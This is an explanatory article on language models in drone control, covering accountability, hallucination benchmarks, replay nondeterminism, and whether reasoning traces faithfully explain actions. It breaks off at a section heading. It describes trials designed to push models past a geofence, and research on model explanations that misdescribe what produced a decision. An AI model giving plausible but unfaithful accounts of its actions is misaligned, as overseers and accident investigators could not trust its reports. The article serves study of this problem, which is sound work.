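# Transparency and accountability of drone decisions made with language models

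## How does a language model take part in a drone's decisions?

A drone, or unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV), is an aircraft with no pilot on board. A language model is a neural network that is trained on text and generates it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Since about 2023, researchers and companies have been connecting language models to drones to turn typed or spoken orders into flight plans, describe what the drone's camera shows, or pick the next manoeuvre. Proposed uses range from wildfire patrols and deliveries to military surveillance. Most of the systems are still prototypes.

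When a drone flight that uses a language model goes wrong, people will want to know what the system did, why, and who is responsible. The answers depend a good deal on where the model sits in the control chain. Ordinary software and a person make most of the decisions when the model only interprets an order, but the model makes many of them when it outputs the flight path.

### From sensors to motors

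Sensors such as cameras, satellite positioning and gyroscopes measure the aircraft and its surroundings. Perception software turns the measurements into information such as a position or a labelled object. A planner decides what the drone should do next. The autopilot, which is conventional flight software, keeps the aircraft stable and carries out the planner's commands by adjusting the motors. Many research drones use PX4 or ArduPilot, two open-source autopilots that communicate through the MAVLink message standard. The autopilot receives commands such as "take off" or "fly to this coordinate" and reports position, battery level and flight mode.

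*An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes an autopilot that corrects the aircraft's attitude hundreds of times a second, while the language model issues commands on a scale of seconds. The drone therefore stays in the air when the model is slow or the link fails. However, stabilisation does not check whether a destination makes sense, so the drone will also fly steadily to the wrong place if the model sends it there.

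*Large Language Model-Assisted UAV Operations and Communications* (Emami, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides the chain into perception, decision and control layers, and assigns decisions to the language model. In this scheme, the decision layer works from descriptions of the scene, not raw sensor data. This matters for tracing errors because if the perception layer reports an obstacle as open ground, the language model may have nothing else to check that report against.

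### Where the model can sit

A language model's most limited role is to interpret an operator's orders. In *Collaborative LLM-Based Agents for Autonomous Multi-UAV Mission Execution*, Ludwig, Tuohy and Finnigan connected GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to three ArduPilot drones. Their prompt lists the functions that the flight software offers and requires the model to reply in a fixed format that a program can read. Given the order "yellow come home, reassign 25-28 to blue", the model returns two function calls, which ordinary code then carries out. One sends the yellow drone back, and the other gives its waypoints (points along a route) to the blue drone. In two of four test flights the system worked nearly as intended, although one drone missed its last waypoint in the wind and needed a manual override. In the other two flights the model-based supervisor did not accept the handover from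 the safety pilots.

A model can also write the program that flies the mission. TypeFly, one of 22 earlier systems in Ramos Silva and Burke's comparison, uses a language model to write a script in a small purpose-made language, which separate software then runs. In twelve of the 22 systems, the model produces a program, a mission file or a parsed order once and takes no further part in controlling the drone. A person can read such a script before take-off, but valid commands do not guarantee a successful flight. In *Taking Flight with Dialogue*, Lim and Khor (2025) tested locally run models with a PX4 quadcopter. Three of the four language-model families they tried produced valid flight commands every time, but the best combination of a language model with a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) completed only 40% of missions.

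Other designs restrict the model to a menu of fixed manoeuvres. DroneServer, which Ramos Silva and Burke built, offers 98 "tools", such as taking off, going to a location or landing. The model requests a tool, reads the result and requests another. The designers added a "wait" tool because a model without one requests forward flight immediately after take-off, and the drone flies into the ground before it has gained height.

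DroneServer treats the model as an untrusted commander. Separate software checks every request, can refuse it, requires extra confirmation for critical commands, and enforces a boundary that the drone may not cross. Such software, which blocks or replaces unsafe commands during flight, is called a runtime guard. When DroneServer manages a long mission, it also sends the drone home at 25% battery and lands it at 10%, without involving the model. In 110 simulated trials designed to induce models to break the boundary, no aircraft left the permitted zone. Eight of eleven models completed at least 90% of the benchmark's six flying missions in simulation. But when a model had to supervise a long survey flight of about 38 minutes, six of nine scored trials failed, partly because the model had to track the mission's state in its own context while the tools reported progress misleadingly.

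Some systems suggest actions to the remote pilot, the person who flies or supervises the drone, instead of acting themselves. *How AI can help frontline drone operators* (2025), from the defence company BAE Systems, describes a controller that accepts spoken or typed instructions, warns of a possible threat and proposes a response. The user can ask for more detail, give the drone a different task, or confirm. This is the company's account of its own product, and it mentions live trials without giving success rates. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) describes a civil counterpart with a "propose-and-confirm" design. Nothing runs until a person explicitly confirms the plan, and any correction becomes a high-priority constraint on the next version. The paper claims that the step from confirmed code to flight completely removes the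 risk of model errors during execution. This seems too strong, because confirmation fixes which plan the drone will fly but removes only the errors that the person notices. It would take experiments to measure how many of the errors people notice.

In the most direct form of control, a vision-language-action model takes images and an instruction and outputs movements rather than only text. In *OpenFlyV2*, Liu, You and colleagues (2026) fitted one with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to a DJI M30T quadcopter. Ten times a second, it generates twelve waypoints from the camera view, the instruction and a compressed memory of the flight so far. In 100 real flights, after a person had typed the instruction and stepped back, the drone passed the right landmarks in order and stopped near the right one 48% of the time. The flight controller still stabilises the drone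 and follows the waypoints, so the model does not drive the motors itself. But the model outputs its route as coordinates, with no written plan for a remote pilot to approve.

According to the survey *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (2026), using a language model is most defensible at levels above direct flight control, where the model can interpret missions, break them into tasks and explain decisions to people. OpenFlyV2's success rate gives some support to this caution, but it comes from a single model with no real-world flight training.

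### On board, on the ground or in the cloud

Designers choose where a model runs separately from what it does. The computer that runs it may be on the drone, at a nearby ground station, or in a distant data centre. OpenFlyV2 runs on a small Nvidia computer on the drone. In *AeroAct* (2026), the model runs on a server that a laboratory drone reaches over a local network, and each output takes about 0.8 seconds. A drone moving at 10 metres per second would travel about eight metres in that time. Similarly, the drone in *WorldVLN* (2026) sends camera images to a remote server, which returns waypoints. DroneServer reaches models through their providers' cloud services.

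Weight and power explain much of this variety. Ramos Silva and Burke cite an on-board system whose 14-billion-parameter model generates five or six tokens a second while drawing up to 220 watts. Cloud hosting keeps the aircraft light and gives it access to the largest models, but makes it dependent on a communication link.

Where the model runs also affects who controls the evidence. If it runs on the drone, the operator (the person or organisation legally responsible for the flights) can in principle keep the exact copy that flew. If it runs in the cloud, the firm that hosts it may be able to change it between flights and may hold part of the record. Published descriptions often don't make clear which arrangement applies. Ramos Silva and Burke counted 59 pairings of a drone system with a model family across the earlier literature. Of these, 23 ran locally and 24 ran in the cloud, and they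 found no disclosure for the other 12. One system described as "cloud-controlled" ran its models on a laptop.

### The five NeLV levels

*Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (Yuan, Deng and colleagues, 2025) presents the most detailed scale of how much of the planning a language model does. Its system, NeLV, divides a mission into steps. A route is a sequence of places to visit, a path adds the waypoints between them, and a trajectory adds the patterns for take-off, landing and tasks such as circling over a site. At each level of the scale, the model takes over one more of these steps.

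| Level | What the language model outputs | What remains outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. LLM-as-Parser | Start point, end point and places of interest | Route planning, path planning, control platform, safety pilot |
| 2. LLM-as-Route-Planner | A route | Path planning, control platform, safety pilot |
| 3. LLM-as-Path-Planner | A path | Control platform, safety pilot |
| 4. LLM-as-Executor | A full trajectory | Safety pilot |
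| 5. LLM-as-Autopilot | Actions, with interpretations that let a person step in | No separate planning stage or routine human role |

Yuan and colleagues state that at Level 5 the model would use maps, air-traffic data and control software much as a qualified pilot would. Although the level's name may suggest otherwise, the model would still not move the control surfaces itself, and the conventional autopilot would remain underneath.

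Their working system is at Level 1. A small model, Phi-4-mini, extracts the details of a mission from conversation, and conventional algorithms plan the flight for the Windracers ULTRA, a fixed-wing cargo drone with a maximum take-off mass of 510 kg. The pilot accepts the text plan, then the route, then the path, before uploading anything to the control platform. Separating the model from the planning algorithms makes it fairly easy to see which component produced what, but also limits the model to extracting the kinds of information that the prompt defines in advance. The remark "this is an urgent medicine delivery" would therefore have no effect on the route.

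Yuan and colleagues stayed at Level 1 because they judged general-purpose models of GPT-4o's generation not capable enough for more. That judgement may be becoming outdated. Ramos Silva and Burke place DroneServer at Level 4, since models from several providers issued flight commands to real aircraft with a safety pilot standing by. Their claim is reasonable for issuing commands, but Level 4 also requires the model to design take-off, landing and mission patterns. These are hardest to design for fixed-wing aircraft, and the real drones in their tests were quadcopters, which can hover. In DroneServer's long managed missions, the model only monitors the flight and does not revise the plan.

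The scale also largely omits vision-language models that only describe what is on the ground for the planner, because it measures planning. A system could be rated Level 1 for planning and still depend on a model's description of a landing site.

### How far practice has got

Chen, Que and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects*, give the broadest picture of how people are combining language models with drones. They screened 997 papers and 1,509 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, kept the 74 papers and 56 projects that combined the two, and then surveyed 52 developers in 15 countries. They sorted the models' work into nine tasks, from parsing commands to writing reports after the flight.

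Developers concentrate on getting drones to move. Generating control logic and commands appears in 71.43% of the projects against 36.48% of the papers. Looking up regulations, maps or other outside knowledge to support a decision shows the opposite pattern, at 8.92% of projects and 20.27% of papers. Chen and colleagues also compared ways of connecting the model to the aircraft:

| Arrangement | Papers | Projects | Developers choosing it in the survey |
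|---|---|---|---|
| Model off the drone, called remotely | 52.7% | 41.07% | 67.3% |
| Model on the drone, assisting the flight controller | 38% | 50% | 82.7% |
| Model on the drone, controlling flight | 5.4% | 10.71% | 26.9% |

The survey column adds up to more than 100% because respondents could pick several arrangements. The categories mix where a model runs with how much authority it has, so a remote model counts in the first row even if it issues flight commands. The low figures in the last row therefore do not measure how often language models influence flight.

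Of the 52 developers, 40.4% had begun a project that combined a language model with a drone, but only 19.05% of that group, or four people, had fully deployed one. Among those who had not started, 54.8% said that existing technology already met their needs, 51.6% said that the models did not perform well enough, and 45.2% named security risks. The developers also rated the maturity of each task from 1 to 5. Report writing and chatbots had the highest average, at 2.96, while command generation, the most common task in the projects, averaged 2.51. One respondent objected that language models "should not be on a critical system due to their 'black box' nature".

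These figures deserve somewhat less weight because only 55 people gave valid responses, out of 802 invited GitHub contributors and an unstated number of industry contacts. People who publish drone code may also differ from commercial operators, and models have improved since the survey. Still, the responses show clear caution among people who build drones.

GovAI, an AI policy research centre, published a more recent assessment of military drones in places where an enemy can cut or jam their connection. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* finds that general-purpose AI still lacks the capability and processing speed to match human drone pilots. Small, narrow models respond quickly but cannot handle many of the complex decisions. Large models can weigh context, but they have not proved reliable under changing conditions and are too slow for many fast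 tasks. More capable models also need chips that are heavier and use more power. GovAI therefore expects sophisticated autonomy to run first on computers off the drone and on small numbers of large, expensive aircraft.

GovAI estimates that, if current hardware limits and efficiency trends hold, it will take at least one to three years before systems as capable as today's best can fit on board most drones. This estimate covers only whether a drone could carry such a model; speed and reliability in flight would need separate progress. For example, Liu and colleagues report that their small model, OpenFlyV2, achieved results broadly comparable to those of GPT-5.5, a much more general model, on five aerial perception tasks, but failed in just over half of its real flights. The Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* also finds that drone autonomy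 is improving but still needs significant pilot involvement.

Civil inspection drones don't normally face jamming, so they can use a large cloud-hosted model sooner than military drones can. In the near term, a civil drone system will therefore probably combine a capable remote model, a conventional autopilot on the aircraft, and a person who approves some of the steps. Using a remote model introduces delays and makes the system dependent on a provider.

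### Transparency, explanation, accountability and liability

Writing on these systems often confuses transparency with explanation. A system is transparent if people entitled to information about how it works and what it did can get that information. An explanation is an account of why the system acted as it did. Emami and colleagues confuse the two when they write that language models improve transparency by generating explanations in ordinary language. A generated explanation is faithful only if it reflects what actually produced the decision.

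In Ludwig and colleagues' flights, a high degree of transparency was not enough to establish why handovers failed. Their interface gave access to the exact prompts and model outputs behind each message. On the second flight, the model-based supervisor rejected the handover and reported that safety conditions were unmet. Even with the records and this stated reason, the team could suggest only a possible discrepancy in the reported altitude. They adjusted the code, but the same failure recurred on the third flight. The handover worked on the fourth flight, after they refined the safety-related part of the prompt.

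Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to answer for a decision and bear its consequences. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm. The same party often has both duties, but not always. A company's insurer may pay an injured person while nobody accounts for the decision that caused the injury. A remote pilot may also have to justify a reckless flight to an employer or an aviation authority even if it harmed no one.

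### An invented case: the tarpaulin

The following case is invented and does not describe a real accident, company or product. It provides one fixed set of facts for discussing explanation and responsibility.

A drone is inspecting a power line when its battery runs low. Its vision-language model labels a tarpaulin in the camera image as clear ground. A planner that uses the same cloud-hosted model chooses to land there. The remote pilot sees the proposed landing on a screen and taps "approve". A man is under the tarpaulin, and the drone injures him as it lands.

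Five parties had a hand in the flight:

- The operator is the organisation legally responsible for running it.
- The remote pilot supervised the drone and approved the landing.
- The drone maker built the aircraft and supplied its autopilot.
- The integrator connected the model to the drone and wrote its prompts and limits.
- The model provider trained the model and hosts it. It had updated the model two days before the accident.

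## Why is it hard to explain what such a drone did?

An accident investigator works backwards from the wreck to find which command reached the motors, which program issued it, and what information the program had at the time. If a language model issued the command, the investigator may recover the command but still be unable to explain why the model issued it, or even get the model to issue it again. This difficulty has several unrelated causes, and only some of them would disappear if a company opened its files.

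### Weights that nobody can read

A language model's parameters are also called its weights. To produce one token, the computer turns the input into lists of numbers, multiplies them by the weights in one layer after another, and ends with a score for every token that could come next. An engineer with full access can print every intermediate number in this calculation, but will not find a rule such as "do not land on fabric". Training spreads what the model learns about fabric across many weights, which also help compute unrelated things. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of networks, can sometimes match a pattern of numbers to a recognisable concept and test the match by altering the pattern. This can explain part of a behaviour, but it cannot yet fully explain why a large model picked one landing site over another.

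Secrecy also makes a drone's decisions hard to explain. GovAI reports that America's leading AI companies keep their models' weights private and may refuse to let militaries run the models in combat zones, where an enemy could steal them. Their customers see only a model's inputs and outputs. Anyone can download and examine an open-weight model, but GovAI says the best ones come from China, so the US military has to weigh the benefit of examining a model against the risk of relying on a Chinese one.

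Private weights also rule out some useful checks. *Fine-Grained Generative Hallucination Detection and Correction for Aerial Image Captioning* (Basak, De and Desarkar, 2026) reviews methods for catching hallucinations, which are details in a model's description that the image does not support. Among them, MetaToken needs the probabilities the model gave to each token, while GLSim and SVAR need the network's internal numbers. None of the three can run when a provider returns only text, so Basak and colleagues built a detector that needs only the image and the caption.

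### What disappears when images become text

In Emami and colleagues' scheme, the planner receives descriptions that condense camera, laser, radar and radio data into concepts such as objects, activities and even inferred intent. Neither the planner nor anyone who later reads only its input can see what the descriptions leave out. Descriptions of telemetry also lose detail, since "battery low" could mean 24% or 11%.

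People leave things out even when they write the descriptions carefully. In *Aerial Mirage*, Basak, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) built AeroCaps, a collection of aerial images with four human captions each. They instructed the ten student annotators to cover all the important objects. For one image of a construction site, reproduced in the paper's supplement, only two of the four captions mention a crane, and only one mentions a circular field. A planner that received a caption without the crane would have no reason to route around it.

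Some detail is lost before the model produces any words. *Recent Advances in Transformer and Large Language Models for UAV Applications* (Kheddar, Habchi and colleagues, 2025) explains how attention-based networks, the family that includes language models, process an image. The software cuts an image of H by W pixels into N = HW/P² square patches, P pixels wide, and converts each patch into a list of numbers.

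Suppose the tarpaulin in the invented case is two metres wide and each pixel covers five centimetres of ground. The tarpaulin is then 40 pixels wide, or two and a half patches if P is 16. If the software first shrinks the picture to a quarter of its width and height to save time, the tarpaulin becomes ten pixels wide and can fit inside one patch. A hand sticking out from under it, about ten centimetres across, shrinks from two pixels to half a pixel. An investigator who opens the stored full-size photograph might therefore see a hand that the model could not have detected.

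### Mistakes in fluent prose

Conventional object detectors return a box, a label and a confidence score. A vision-language model can return whole sentences, which read equally well whether they are right or wrong. The supplement to *Aerial Mirage* prints a description of a city street that InstructBLIP, a model from 2023, generated from a drone image. The description mentions at least ten cars, several motorcycles, bicycles and pedestrians "adding to the lively atmosphere". Annotators marked the motorcycles as a hallucination, although the wording presents them no differently from the real cars. The annotators also found a position error and noted that the description left out trees and street lights.

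The team published these annotations as the Labelled Illusion Dataset, which covers captions by InstructBLIP and by LLaVA, another model from 2023. The version used in the 2026 follow-up holds 6,116 image-caption pairs. Of the 1,232 pairs in the test portion, 627 (51%) contain at least one hallucination. That rate describes two old models and shouldn't be read as the error rate of a drone system today. The unusual viewpoint doesn't fully explain the hallucinations, because LLaVA also hallucinated in 77.11% of its descriptions of a sample of ordinary photographs.

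*AirCopBench* (Zha, Fan and colleagues, 2025) made a wider comparison. It contains 14,610 multiple-choice questions about 2,920 sets of pictures, each set taken at the same moment by two to six drones. Some pictures are real and others simulated, and the team chose scenes with blur, shadow, noise or obstructions. Of the 40 models tested without special training, the best, Ovis2-16B, answered 59.17% of the questions correctly, compared with 78.25% for people and 23.47% for random guessing. The best model was therefore about 19 percentage points below people, a gap the paper reports as 24.38% of the human score.

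Some of the results for individual tasks matter more here than the average:

| Task | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 88.89% | 44.44% | 27.16% | 23.46% |
| Rating image quality | 90.48% | 29.76% | 15.48% | 19.51% |
| Judging whether an image is usable for detection | 91.46% | 48.78% | 36.59% | 19.51% |

If a model cannot detect that an image is poor, its description of the image is unlikely to include a warning. An investigator would then find a normal-looking sentence in the record, with no sign that it was based on a poor image.

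Some of AirCopBench's questions seem ambiguous, since people scored only 42.86% on those about which drone was closer to the scene or the angle of its view. GPT-4o also helped to write part of the benchmark on which it was later tested. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may score higher than 59.17%. Training on aerial examples from the benchmark also raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 47.33% to 74.30%.

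Evidence on 2026 models is more indirect because it measures how well a model checks captions, which may differ from how well it writes them. In their follow-up, Basak and colleagues asked GPT-5.4-mini to find the hallucinated words in the LLaVA and InstructBLIP captions. They scored it with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines the share of flagged words that were wrong with the share of wrong words that the model flagged. GPT-5.4-mini scored 51.10, not far above the 43.01 a program would get by marking every caption correct. With a small amount of step-by-step reasoning, it scored 70.04. InternVL3-8B, an older open-weight model that the team trained on aerial captions, scored 79.31. GPT-5.4-mini is also a reduced version of a larger model, which may perform differently.

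Automatic correction also has side effects. Basak and colleagues passed the suspect words to a second model, which rewrote the caption. Human annotators checked 100 captions and found 80 less hallucinated than before and one more hallucinated. But when a caption called a car a "truck" and the second model had no access to the image, it either replaced the word with "vehicle" or deleted it and left a broken sentence. A drone with such a corrector would also record two descriptions of the same scene, and an investigator would need to know which one the planner received.

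Other work suggests that the problem persists. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) notes that large vision-language models often locate small objects less accurately than detectors designed for aerial images. *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents* (2026) points out that testing one skill at a time cannot show whether errors compound when a model must perceive, plan and report in the same mission.

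A model may even describe a picture that it never received. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that in a study by Asadi, O'Sullivan, Cao and colleagues, every frontier model tested confidently supplied visual details without any image input. In some cases, newer versions did so more often than older ones. The study concerns general-purpose models, but the implication for drones is fairly direct. If a radio link drops a camera frame and the software doesn't detect the loss, the planner may receive a plausible description that isn't based on any image.

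### Random choice, and why a replay may disagree

An obvious way to investigate a decision is to give the model the same input again. This works less well than one might expect, because most systems choose tokens partly at random. The scores that the network produces for the possible next tokens are called logits. Software converts them into probabilities and then draws one token:

p(i) ∝ exp(logit_i / T)

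Here p(i) is the probability of token i, and ∝ means that the software scales the results to add up to 1. T is the temperature, a setting that the integrator or the provider chooses. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the token with the highest score, and a high one spreads it more evenly across the tokens.

Suppose the planner has two options, "land here" with a logit of 2.0 and "fly on" with a logit of 1.5. At temperature T = 1, exp(2.0) is 7.39 and exp(1.5) is 4.48, so the probabilities are about 62% and 38%. Two replays agree if both land (0.62 × 0.62, or about 39%) or both fly on (0.38 × 0.38, or about 14%), so they disagree about 47% of the time. At T = 0.2, the probability of landing rises to about 92%, and two replays disagree about 14% of the time.

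A flight plan contains many tokens. If ten of them were independent choices as close as this one, two runs at T = 0.2 would match completely only about 22% of the time. Real plans usually repeat more often, because most token choices in a structured command are much less close. But each token depends on the ones before it, so one close choice near the beginning can change the rest of the plan.

One replay is therefore weak evidence. It can differ from the original even if the model did not malfunction, and it can match even if the original decision was close to a 50/50 chance. By running the same input 400 times, an investigator could estimate the 62% chance of landing to within about five percentage points, but this would not show why the network scored the options at 2.0 and 1.5.

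Setting the temperature T to 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software instead picks the highest-scoring token every time. This removes the random draw but does not guarantee an identical replay, because computers round numbers, and the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, one common 16-bit format cannot represent 2049, so 2048 + 1 gives 2048. Adding 1 to 2048 twice therefore gives 2048, while adding the two 1s together first and then adding 2048 gives 2050.

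A graphics processor splits such sums among many small units, and the order of addition can vary with the chip, the software version and the number of other customers' requests the server is handling. The resulting differences in the sums are usually tiny and matter only when two logits nearly tie, but then the model can pick a different token, and the rest of the text follows from it. Operators can fix the chip, the software and the order of addition if they run the model on their own hardware, but generally not if they rent a shared model in the cloud.

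Rerunning the software is also easier than repeating the flight. The wind and light are different on a second flight over the same field, so the model receives different camera images from the start.

### Changes between one flight and the next

An investigator may test a different model from the one the drone used. The results table in *AirCopBench* lists "GPT-4o-2024-11-20" and "Claude-Sonnet-4-20250514", which are dated, alongside the undated "Qwen-Max-VL-latest". A provider can move a label such as "latest" to new weights without the customer changing any code. Even when the name is dated, the provider may change the software that serves the model or the way it resizes images. The resulting unannounced changes in behaviour are called version drift.

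The integrator can also change what a model reports seeing, by editing the wording of the prompt. The supplement to *Aerial Mirage* describes a trial in which LLaVA was shown two pictures of car parks with sample captions and asked to describe a third picture. LLaVA repeated much of the sample text, including the claim that "at least 13 cars" were visible. An integrator who adds a sample description of a safe landing site to a drone's prompt could similarly make the model describe later sites as safer than they are. The same sensitivity to wording may explain why Ludwig and colleagues' handover succeeded after a prompt change.

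Some systems also search stored documents, such as maps, manuals or regulations, and paste the relevant passages into the prompt. If an employee edits the landing guidance on Monday, the model works from different instructions on Tuesday, even though the weights, the code and the operator's order have not changed. Anyone reconstructing the flight would need the passage as it read at the time, which is one reason for the logging proposals discussed in a later section.

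### Compressed copies on the aircraft

A model that runs on the drone is often a compressed copy of one its developers tested on larger computers. The usual method, quantisation, stores each weight with fewer bits. Eight billion weights take 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Basak and colleagues estimate that their eight-billion-parameter detector needs about 19 gigabytes in 16-bit form, including working memory, and suggest quantisation to make it lighter.

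Rounding the weights shifts the logits. Suppose it changed the logits in the earlier example from 2.0 for landing and 1.5 for flying on to 1.7 and 1.8. At T = 0, the drone would land with the original model and fly on with the compressed one. Average accuracy could stay almost the same, because the compressed model may get some cases right that the original got wrong. A good average score therefore doesn't show that the two models would make the same decision about a particular tarpaulin.

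Developers sometimes use a smaller model from the same family instead. The smaller model has its own weights, and its strengths can differ in unexpected ways. In Zha and colleagues' results, InternVL3-78B scores higher than InternVL3-8B on average (55.38% to 52.18%) but lower at counting objects (24.69% to 30.86%). In a more extreme case, Basak and colleagues found that InternVL3-2B, without extra training, did not follow their instructions and labelled every caption error-free, which InternVL3-8B did not do. An investigator who tests the large model in a laboratory may therefore learn little about the smaller one on the drone.

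### When the autopilot overrides the planner

Failsafes are fixed responses to dangerous conditions such as a low battery, a lost radio link or an unreliable position estimate. PX4 and ArduPilot can respond by holding position, returning home or landing, even if the planner has requested something else. DroneServer adds its own battery rules on long missions.

An engineer can easily read each of these rules, but the drone's behaviour becomes hard to explain when they are combined with a planner whose input may not show that they have taken effect. The planner's last message might read "continue to the next pylon" while the aircraft is already descending. If someone later asks the model why the drone landed, it may also give a plausible reason for a landing it never ordered.

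Slow models make such mix-ups more likely. Kheddar and colleagues rate the delay of language models on drones as "very high" and their suitability for real-time use as low. A command can arrive after a failsafe has changed the flight mode. Depending on its settings, the autopilot may then reject the command or let it cancel the failsafe. To work out which happened, an investigator must match the model's messages to the autopilot's flight log, and the two may come from computers whose clocks show different times.

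### Faults that would look alike in the tarpaulin case

Someone standing in the field would have seen a drone descend onto a tarpaulin. At least six different faults could produce that sight:

| Fault | What happened inside the system |
|---|---|
| Misread picture | The image was good, but the model took the tarpaulin for bare ground |
| Missing picture | The camera frame never arrived, and the model described a plausible field |
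| Lost detail | The model detected a sheet on the ground, but the output format allowed only "clear" or "blocked" |
| Close random choice | Another site scored almost as high, and the draw happened to fall on this one |
| Version drift | The update two days earlier changed how the model labels fabric |
| Failsafe | The battery reached its limit, and the autopilot landed without regard to the plan |

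The invented case specifies a wrong label and a planned landing, which rules out a pure failsafe. A real investigator would start without those facts. The autopilot's log would probably show whether a failsafe caused the landing, and the stored image would show whether a frame was missing. Telling an ordinary misreading from version drift is harder, because both leave a good image with the label "clear ground". The investigator would need to run that image many times on both the old and the new model, which is impossible if the provider has deleted the old one.

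The remote pilot's tap on "approve" doesn't help tell these faults apart either, because it looks the same in the record whether the screen showed an accurate summary of a bad decision or a summary that left out the important detail.

Older autopilots share some of these problems: they also act on faulty sensor readings, run firmware that manufacturers update, sometimes contain secret code, and override pilots with failsafes. Nobody can fully understand the ordinary neural networks that some drones already use to detect objects. But an engineer with the source code of a conventional autopilot can find the rule that triggered a landing, run the recorded measurements through the same firmware, and expect nearly the same commands. In the tarpaulin case, that would probably be enough to show that the autopilot carried out the landing correctly. Most of the remaining work would be to explain why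 the model output "clear ground" before the landing.

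## Do the model's stated reasons show why the drone acted?

Emami and colleagues expect a drone's own explanations to make it more transparent, and Chen and colleagues make a similar claim about the status summaries and reports that a model writes after a flight. But Emami and colleagues' survey also describes language models as black boxes whose failures are hard to trace. A black box can still produce readable text, but that text makes the drone more transparent only if it accurately reflects what produced the decision.

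Drone researchers often describe the quality of a model's written reasoning rather than whether it shows why the drone acted. The navigation system in *FlightGPT* (2025) takes a map image and an instruction, writes out its reasoning, and infers the target's location. The paper calls this reasoning "more complete, coherent, and fluent". In *AERMANI-VLM* (2025), a structured prompt makes the model write step-by-step reasoning for a drone that handles objects, while separate software provides low-level control. A reader can judge whether such reasoning is complete and fluent without knowing how the model chose its action.

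### Useful reasons and true reasons

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves the model's performance. A reasoning trace can be functional without being faithful. For example, writing a trace gives the network more computation before it outputs an action, which may improve performance even if the trace misdescribes that computation.

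The order in which such a model generates its output shows how the two can come apart. The model first writes a trace z from its observation o (the camera images and the vehicle's own motion), then generates an action a:

π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) × π(a | z, o)

Here π is the probability that the model assigns to an output. The last term contains the image o as well as the trace z, so the action can depend directly on the image, whatever the trace contains.

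Foutter and colleagues give the example of a car that changes lanes while its model generates the explanation that a fallen tree blocks the way. If the tree is the real cause, the car should drive straight on when someone removes the tree from the image. An explanation that a model generates after acting calls for even more caution because it cannot have influenced the action.

### Comparing reasons with driving

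The study's evidence comes from cars, starting with Alpamayo, a family of Nvidia driving models that take camera images and output a written reason and a path. The team compared a version trained to imitate annotated driving with one also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better outputs. For 200 samples, an annotator viewed the image and judged whether the two versions' written reasons differed in substance and whether each matched the scene. The team separately measured how far each predicted path strayed from the recorded one, sideways and along the road.

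If the reasons determined the paths, better paths should mostly come with better reasons. Sideways error improved most reliably when the annotator preferred the newer version's reason, but it also improved when the two reasons were equally poor and when the older version's reason was better. When the two reasons were similar, the newer version's error along the road improved by comparable amounts whether or not the reasons matched the scene.

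Foutter and colleagues call this link between reasons and driving weak and inconclusive. The comparison suggests that good driving is poor evidence that the accompanying reason is sound. It doesn't prove that the reasons were unfaithful, because a path can improve through fine steering that nobody would expect a short explanation to mention.

### Five checks and a critic called Pinocchio

The team next trained a planner that always writes a scene description, a justification, a named manoeuvre, and 24 waypoints covering the next six seconds, in that order. Five checks compare these parts with the image and with each other. The right-hand column shows the checks applied to the invented tarpaulin case.

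| Parts compared | Question in the driving study | Equivalent for the tarpaulin landing |
|---|---|---|
| Image and description | Does the description match the camera image? | Does the picture show clear ground? |
| Description and justification | Does the justification follow from the description? | Does "clear ground" support "safe to land"? |
| Justification and manoeuvre | Does the named manoeuvre fit the justification? | Does "safe to land" fit the command "land"? |
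| Manoeuvre and path | Do the waypoints carry out the manoeuvre? | Do the waypoints lead down to the ground? |
| Justification and path | Do the waypoints fit the justification directly? | Do they lead to the spot described as safe? |

Each check scores 1 or 0, and the trace's score is the product of all five, so a single failure makes the whole trace inconsistent. Comparing the justification directly with the path catches contradictions that comparing each with the manoeuvre would miss. For instance, the manoeuvre "speed adaptation" could fit both a justification for slowing down and a path that speeds up.

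People cannot check every trace during training, so Foutter and colleagues built Pinocchio, a critic that estimates whether each pair is consistent. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, label 40,000 traces, some of which they had deliberately corrupted, and used the labels to train Pinocchio, a vision-language model with four billion parameters. Four people labelled 100 traces, and Gemini agreed with their majority on 87% to 95% of examples, depending on the check. On 250 held-out examples, Pinocchio's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent cases) was 87%.

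The team then trained the planner on about 100,000 driving scenes, rewarding it for accurate paths, high scores from Pinocchio and correct formatting. They compared it with planners that started from the same point but received different rewards. This table gives the share of outputs that passed each check on about 20,000 German scenes, after training on American ones:

| Check | Rewarded for path accuracy only | Rewarded for matching expert reasoning | Rewarded by Pinocchio |
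|---|---|---|---|
| Image and description | 51.7% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Description and justification | 72.7% | 89.9% | 86.4% |
| Justification and manoeuvre | 95.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Manoeuvre and path | 73.6% | 78.3% | 82.5% |
| Justification and path | 59.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| All five | 43.4% | 57.5% | 61.4% |

The paper's headline gains of 4% and 18% are percentage-point differences from the bottom row. The Pinocchio planner had a path error nearly 4% larger than that of the planner trained only for accuracy. It also did worse than the planner trained to match expert reasoning on the two checks that involve the scene description, which are the ones Pinocchio judged least accurately. Almost four in ten of the Pinocchio planner's outputs still failed at least one check.

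The gains are also harder to interpret because Gemini both produced the labels Pinocchio learned from and judged the final results, so part of the improvement may be closer agreement with Gemini. Gemini also wrote the example reasons that the planner first learned from. For each example, it was given the path the car had actually driven and had to write a justification without mentioning that path. The planner therefore learned from plausible reasons that another model had written after the event.

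### When a hazard appears in the picture

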